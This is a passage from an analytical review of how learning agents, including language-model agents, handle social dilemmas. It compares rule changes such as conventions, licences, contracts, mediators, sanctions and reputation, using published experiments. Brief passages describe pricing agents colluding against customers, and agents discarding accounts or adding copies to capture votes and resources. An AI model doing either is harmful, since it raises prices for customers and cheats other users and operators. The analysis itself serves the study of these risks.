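Duque and colleagues prove that the formula's added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not disturb an existing equilibrium. They present this as a sign of stability, but it also applies to bad equilibria. The term would not push two agents that have already settled on always defecting toward cooperation, so the method is better suited to preventing a social pathology than to correcting one.

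Training also uses the other agents' rewards to estimate their advantages. A laboratory that trains all the agents knows these rewards, but a company training against real competitors would have to guess them.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two agents, which adds up the advantages of all the other agents and multiplies the total by the same measure of the agent's own past. Each of the others gets the same weight whether or not it has cooperated, so the adjustment alone does not direct retaliation at whichever agent caused the harm.

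*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models to cooperate and resist exploitation. This training changes the model's weights, so only someone with access to them can apply it. A user who rents a model from a provider can change its instructions but not its weights.

Owners may be most eager to use such learners where cooperation between the learners would harm the public. A method that helps selfish agents escape mutual defection could also help rival sellers' pricing programs avoid competing, which would raise prices for customers. A difference reward would not have this effect if the global objective G included the buyers' welfare, but the sellers would have no reason to choose that G.

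## Remedies that change the rules: conventions, allocation, agreements and sanctions

Difference rewards and opponent-aware learning require access to an agent's training. A designer without that access can still change the rules under which the agents interact. Turner discussed three ways to do this in 1993: conventions, privatisation of the resource, and "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". The last phrase comes from Hardin's 1968 essay, where he proposed such coercion as the alternative to letting each family decide how many children to have.

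### Conventions

A convention is a shared rule of behaviour, which a designer can write into the programs or the agents can learn. Some conventions need no enforcement. Once everyone drives on the right, for example, nobody gains by driving on the left. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the rule that sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server was similar, because an agent that ignored it would usually have joined a longer queue.

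In a social dilemma, each agent gains by breaking the convention. Suppose the twenty agents in the processor example follow a rota, with ten using the processor on odd days and ten on even days, and each averages 5 units a day. An agent that enters on its day off gets 7.1 units instead of 2, so an ordinary Q-learner would soon stop following the rota.

The designer can prevent this by putting the rota in a part of the program that learning cannot alter. This works if one designer writes all the agents, but it brings back the hand-written rules that learning was supposed to replace. The other agents can also retaliate. If all twenty crowd in after a breach, the offender gets 3 units a day, and after three days it has lost more than the 5.1 units it gained. But the agents that kept to the rota lose just as much each day, without having gained anything from the breach.

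### Rules that language models vote for

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could develop their own conventions for a fishery. Each agent had a personal rule and the group had a shared one, both in ordinary language. Some agents started with an altruistic personal rule, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did.

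In each round, an agent chose a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch was proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock. It had to eat a fixed amount of fish, and it starved if its balance fell below zero. It could also punish another agent by reducing its balance. The agents saw one another's efforts and payoffs, proposed new shared rules and voted on them. Unlike the agents in GovSim, they were not told how their catches would affect the lake.

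Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs in each condition. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved. With the published settings, ten agents share a lake that holds 300 fish and can replace at most 15 a round when growth is slow and 45 when it is fast. With fast growth, groups based on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while those based on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. With slow growth, most groups collapsed early, although the larger models lasted longer when they started with altruistic rules.

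To find out what helped, the researchers removed voting, information about successful peers, or both, in groups based on three of the models.

| What the agents could use | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Voting and information about peers | About 23 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The first figure is calculated from the other three and a reported average of 21.0 rounds, assuming that this average covers all four versions equally. Voting seems to have been more useful than learning from peers. Learning from peers added little by itself, perhaps because the agent with the highest payoff in a fishery may be the one that is overfishing.

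The benefit of voting varied by model. With voting only, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while groups based on the other two models lasted 32.3. Groups that started with selfish rules lasted longest, at 38.2 rounds. However, a run also ended when the first agent starved, and some altruistic groups caught too little to feed everyone, so the longer runs do not mean that selfish agents protected the lake better.

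### Enforcing a bad rule

A group can vote for a rule that harms it. In the fast-growing lake, the first shared rule in the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o groups was for everyone to fish at full effort, on the assumption that the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1's group had reduced the target to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's group took until about round 30. Strictly punishing agents who broke the first rule would have forced them to overfish.

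Human norms can have the same problem. Boyd and Richerson (2018), in *Tragedy revisited*, describe the Turkana, East African herders who have no police or courts but organise cattle raids by hundreds of warriors. Community members punish cowards and deserters, so following the norm is in each warrior's interest. Boyd and Richerson point out that such punishment can sustain very different norms, even in similar environments. It can therefore stabilise a useless or harmful norm as well as a good one. The raids also harm the people who lose their cattle, just as an agreement between sellers can harm buyers.

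Regularly revising the rules reduces the first danger. In the same Science forum as Boyd and Richerson, the historian Tine De Moor reports that European commons that lasted for centuries often changed their rules. The voting agents could change theirs every round, but revision helps only if they can tell that a rule is failing before the fish are gone. Revision also does not help outsiders unless they have a say in the rules.

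### Dividing the resource

Privatisation gives each user a part of the resource that others cannot take. In the fish-stock model, four users who share one stock leave 50 percent of it in the water each season. If each had its own pond that grew by the same rule, each would leave 80 percent, as a single planner would, because nobody else could catch what it left.

The operator could issue ten licences for the processor and refuse entry to agents without one, which would give the maximum total of 100 units. A fee can achieve the same result, but only if it is set within a narrow range. With licences, the operator only has to know how many agents the processor can serve, and small errors reduce the total only slightly. Nine licences would give 94 units and eleven would give 96, whereas a fee set slightly too high would empty the processor.

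The operator still has to decide who gets the licences. An agent with a licence gains 6 units, so giving licences away favours the recipients. The operator could rotate them, or auction them and share the proceeds.

Fixed shares also waste capacity when demand varies. Suppose the processor can do 80 units of useful work a day, and ten agents each need 16 units on half of all days and nothing on the others. Their busy days are independent, and unfinished work does not carry over. If each agent owns 8 units, it completes only half its work on a busy day and leaves its share idle on a quiet one, so the group completes 40 units a day on average. If the agents share the whole capacity and ask only for what they need, they complete about 70.

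Trading can recover much of this loss, because an idle agent can sell its share to a busy one. The agents need a market that can keep up with changing demand, such as the auctions Wellman used. With a processor, which can switch tasks in milliseconds, trading may use more computing time than it saves.

A designer can divide storage, processor time or a communication channel because each user's consumption is easy to measure. Natural resources are often harder to divide. Ruth Meinzen-Dick, writing in the same forum as Boyd and Richerson, points out that groundwater is mostly invisible, so users have trouble seeing where an aquifer ends or how one farmer's pumping affects another's supply. Some system properties cannot be divided at all, such as the variety of programs that protects a group from a fault in any one of them.

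Ownership also depends on enforcement. Dietz and colleagues trace the economic case for a single owner to fishery models from the 1950s, in which fishers with open access fish past the point of greatest profit because none of them considers the costs they add for others. In the following decades, many governments took ownership of forests, pastures and fisheries. The results were sometimes disastrous, because the new laws made existing local rules illegal and the governments often could not afford to monitor the resources. Many of these resources became open to everyone in practice. A processor with ten licences would have the same problem if no one checked who was using it.

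### How groups govern a commons

For a long time, the main proposals for managing common-pool resources were private markets and government control. *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources* (Carpenter, 1998) describes how advocates applied each largely in isolation, although some local institutions successfully combined elements of both. Ostrom added another option, regulation by the users themselves. Dietz and colleagues summarise three decades of research, which found some cases of ruin, some of lasting success and many in between. Communication, trust and the expectation of meeting again sometimes allowed groups to make and enforce their own rules.

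Meinzen-Dick lists, in the Science forum, several conditions that Ostrom found successful groups had in common. The table illustrates each with a possible equivalent for programs that share a processor. These equivalents do not come from Ostrom.

| Condition | Possible equivalent for programs |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the agents that may use the processor |
| Rules that suit local needs | Limits based on this processor's load |
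| Users help to make the rules | Owners, or their agents, propose limits and vote |
| Outsiders respect the rules | The data centre does not override the group's limits |
| Monitoring | A log of each agent's use |
| Graduated sanctions | A slower service after one breach, suspension after several |
| Dispute resolution | A way to challenge a mistaken log entry |
| Nested layers | Limits for one processor within limits for the whole network |

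These conditions come from comparing groups, so they do not guarantee success. The evidence for graduated sanctions, which grow with repeated violations, is disputed. De Moor describes a study of 30 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Those that survived for more than 200 years hardly ever had such sanctions, and those that survived longest had the fewest rules with penalties. De Moor suggests that their compulsory meetings helped members understand why the rules mattered. But the penalties may not have shortened the life of the other commons, because groups with more trouble may have written more penalties in response.

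Meinzen-Dick also reports an intervention in India in which villagers played a game about choosing crops and watched the simulated groundwater fall. Communities that played it were significantly more likely than comparison communities to adopt groundwater rules. Research on both historical and present-day commons therefore suggests that users' understanding is important. Language-model agents may also benefit from explanation and discussion, as they did in GovSim, but an ordinary Q-learner cannot use an explanation.

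### Contracts between learners

An agreement must change the rewards to influence agents that respond only to reward. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets reinforcement learners agree to such changes through contracts. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents based on their actions. The transfers sum to zero, so the contract itself adds no reward. The contract takes effect if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game.

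In their prisoner's dilemma, the contract requires a player who defects to pay the other 1.5 units.

| Actions | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | Defector 0, cooperator −3 | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

With the contract, cooperating yields half a unit more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Both players prefer to sign because each expects a payoff of −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

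Christoffersen and colleagues extend this to games with many steps, such as harvesting apples. They present a proof that if all agents can see the whole state, and contracts can attach large enough payments to any action, agents will settle on behaviour that maximises total reward. The result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game. This rules out threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out.

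The conclusion holds only if each agent votes as though its own vote decided whether the contract took effect. If two agents refuse, neither can bring the contract into force by accepting alone, so everyone refusing can also be an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that whoever breaks the contract can be identified, but in a real fishery, a fall in the stock may show that someone overfished without showing who.

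The proposer of a contract can take the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could also require the other player to pay it 1 unit on signing. Both would then cooperate, and the proposer would get 0 and its partner −2, which is what the partner would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, though the unfairness matters little if one company owns all the agents.

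A contract could also solve the processor problem. Suppose each agent inside pays 3 units, and the ten outside share the money. Each of the twenty then gets 5 units, compared with 3 when they crowd in. An eleventh agent would get only 4.1 after paying, so it has no reason to enter.

If the contract could bind nineteen agents without the twentieth, the twentieth would gain by refusing. It could enter for free and collect 8 units once one of the others had moved out to relieve the crowding. The veto removes this incentive because a refusal cancels the contract for everyone. But it also lets any agent block the agreement by mistake or demand a better deal.

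Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in several games, including river cleaning, apple harvesting and merging traffic. They also developed a method for training agents with contracts. In the river and apple games, agents trained this way did about as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose every agent's actions and had the same amount of training. A fully trained controller could match any result the contract produced, so where the contract did better, the controller had not finished learning.

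In all these games, the software makes the transfers automatically, so an agent cannot sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Contracts between separate companies would need another way to enforce payment, such as a deposit held by someone they both trust.

### Paying to punish

Agents can also enforce a rule by punishing one another, but someone has to give up resources to do it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025) studied this in a public goods game with seven copies of a language model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that did not. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's common fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent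 or to give it one.

If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, a free-rider gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. If the other six each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. But if only five punish, it loses 15 and comes out slightly ahead. Each punisher would prefer to save its token and leave the punishment to the rest. This second-order free-riding can undermine a sanction even when the other six all want the free-rider to stop.

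Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared traditional language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did not tell the agents what goal to pursue.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices that were free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional models** | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
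| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The reasoning models contributed less, and some often free-rode. But o3-mini at low and medium effort rarely did, and its agents mostly contributed a fixed, moderate amount. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort are weak evidence because they come from one run each.

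Sanctions also do not explain the traditional models' success very well. GPT-4o agents never punished anyone, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama agents gave about twenty rewards for every punishment. In the human experiment that the researchers based their design on, punishments outnumbered rewards by 1.66 to 1. The possibility of punishment may have deterred free-riding, but the traditional models may also have been inclined to contribute from the start.

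Punishment can lower payoffs by more than cooperation raises them. Under the payoff rules, the contributions in the high-effort o3-mini run would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens a round without sanctions. Each agent actually received 37, fewer than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must account for the loss.

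Automatic enforcement can avoid second-order free-riding. A processor can suspend an agent that exceeds its limit without requiring any other agent to give something up at that moment. Users still need to pay for the system, but a compulsory charge can collect the money before anyone breaks a rule. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of punishing as zero in their published settings. If the language-model runs used that value, their results are little evidence of whether agents will accept a loss to enforce a rule.

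### Comparing the mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies using the same six language models and four social dilemmas. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return, and a game in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points.

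They tested repeated play with the same partners, reputation, contracts and mediators. A mediator is a program that agents can let choose for them, using a rule they know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. In this version, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player does not delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting, and a self-interested agent risks nothing by delegating.

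For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design and the group voted for one. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff with all six models | Payoff after successful models spread |
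|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' histories | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' histories only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error for repeated play and mediators overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected, with or without extended reasoning. This differs from what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found, but the two studies used different instructions. An agent that defects in a single round after being told to maximise its own points is following its instructions. The comparison therefore does not show that newer models are less inclined to cooperate.

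The last column contrasts with the results of Willis and colleagues, whose simulated users copied successful peers and ended up with low welfare in groups of 64. Under the mechanisms in the table, copying success increased cooperation because models that cooperated conditionally earned more. But Tewolde and colleagues used groups of only two or three, so their results do not show whether 64 agents could agree on a contract, or whether repeated play would work in a group where retaliating against one member harms everyone.

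Contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning averaged 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent. The models also differed in how well they designed contracts. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did, but in the trust game most models achieved this only 50 to 67 percent of the time. One good proposal was often enough, since the whole group could adopt it.

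Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the more detailed form of reputation can all support full cooperation as an equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The mechanisms therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game.

### Reputation and false identities

Reputation did worst in the comparison, although it is the obvious choice for agents that keep meeting new partners. A simple record of who defected gives the same mark to a free-rider and to an agent that defects to punish one. A record that includes the partners' histories can distinguish the two. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, however, the extra information lowered the average payoff from 32 to 23 percent, perhaps because the models had trouble using a long history.

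Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski also had little success with reinforcement learners. They gave ten apple-harvesting agents access to a central reputation score, which fell for any agent that took an isolated apple or fired its beam. The score had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality. The researchers suggest that the agents' policies may have been too similar for them to learn whom to trust. The agents also had to learn by trial and error what the score meant, and the experiment did not directly change any agent's reward.

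Even a useful score depends on knowing who an agent is. Software can get a new account more easily than a person can get a new identity, and a bad record disappears with the old account. Tewolde and colleagues' models cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had cooperated in the previous round. If deployed agents behaved the same way, an agent could gain by discarding even a good record.

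Copies create a similar problem for voting and equal shares. If one owner among twenty adds 19 copies of its agent, it controls 20 of 39 accounts, enough to win every majority vote and claim 51 percent of the resource. An operator can limit this by giving votes and shares to verified owners instead of accounts. It can also require a deposit for each new account, although a deposit large enough to deter fraud may keep out honest newcomers. A fee for each unit of use avoids the problem, because twenty copies together pay the same for 100 units as one agent does.

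### Agents with different owners

Licences, contracts and mediators need someone with the power to refuse entry, move payments or act for the agents. When the agents have different owners, those owners must first accept a common authority, and they may disagree about who should run it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that coordination lasts only while participants regard the arrangement as legitimate, and that otherwise they resist it, find ways around it or leave.

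Boyd and Richerson think shared problems are hardest to solve when they span societies with few common norms or institutions, as climate change does. Matthew Jackson adds in the same forum that a solution with large total gains may still leave some parties worse off. He recommends negotiating several issues together, so that a party that loses on one can gain on another. Owners of software agents could do the same, for example by trading processor time for storage.

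Repeated play needs the least authority, since the agents enforce cooperation themselves. It also worked well for small groups in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment once the less successful models had become rare. Larger groups can sometimes make progress with limited common rules. A 2006 United Nations resolution on bottom fishing in international waters required states to assess the likely damage beforehand, take measures to avoid it and report what they had done. Kristina Gjerde and Harriet Harden-Davies credit it with protecting vast areas of the deep seabed, although enforcement on the high seas remains weak overall and a few states can still block stronger measures. Companies that share a network could start similarly by publishing how much of it their agents use before agreeing on who may limit that use.
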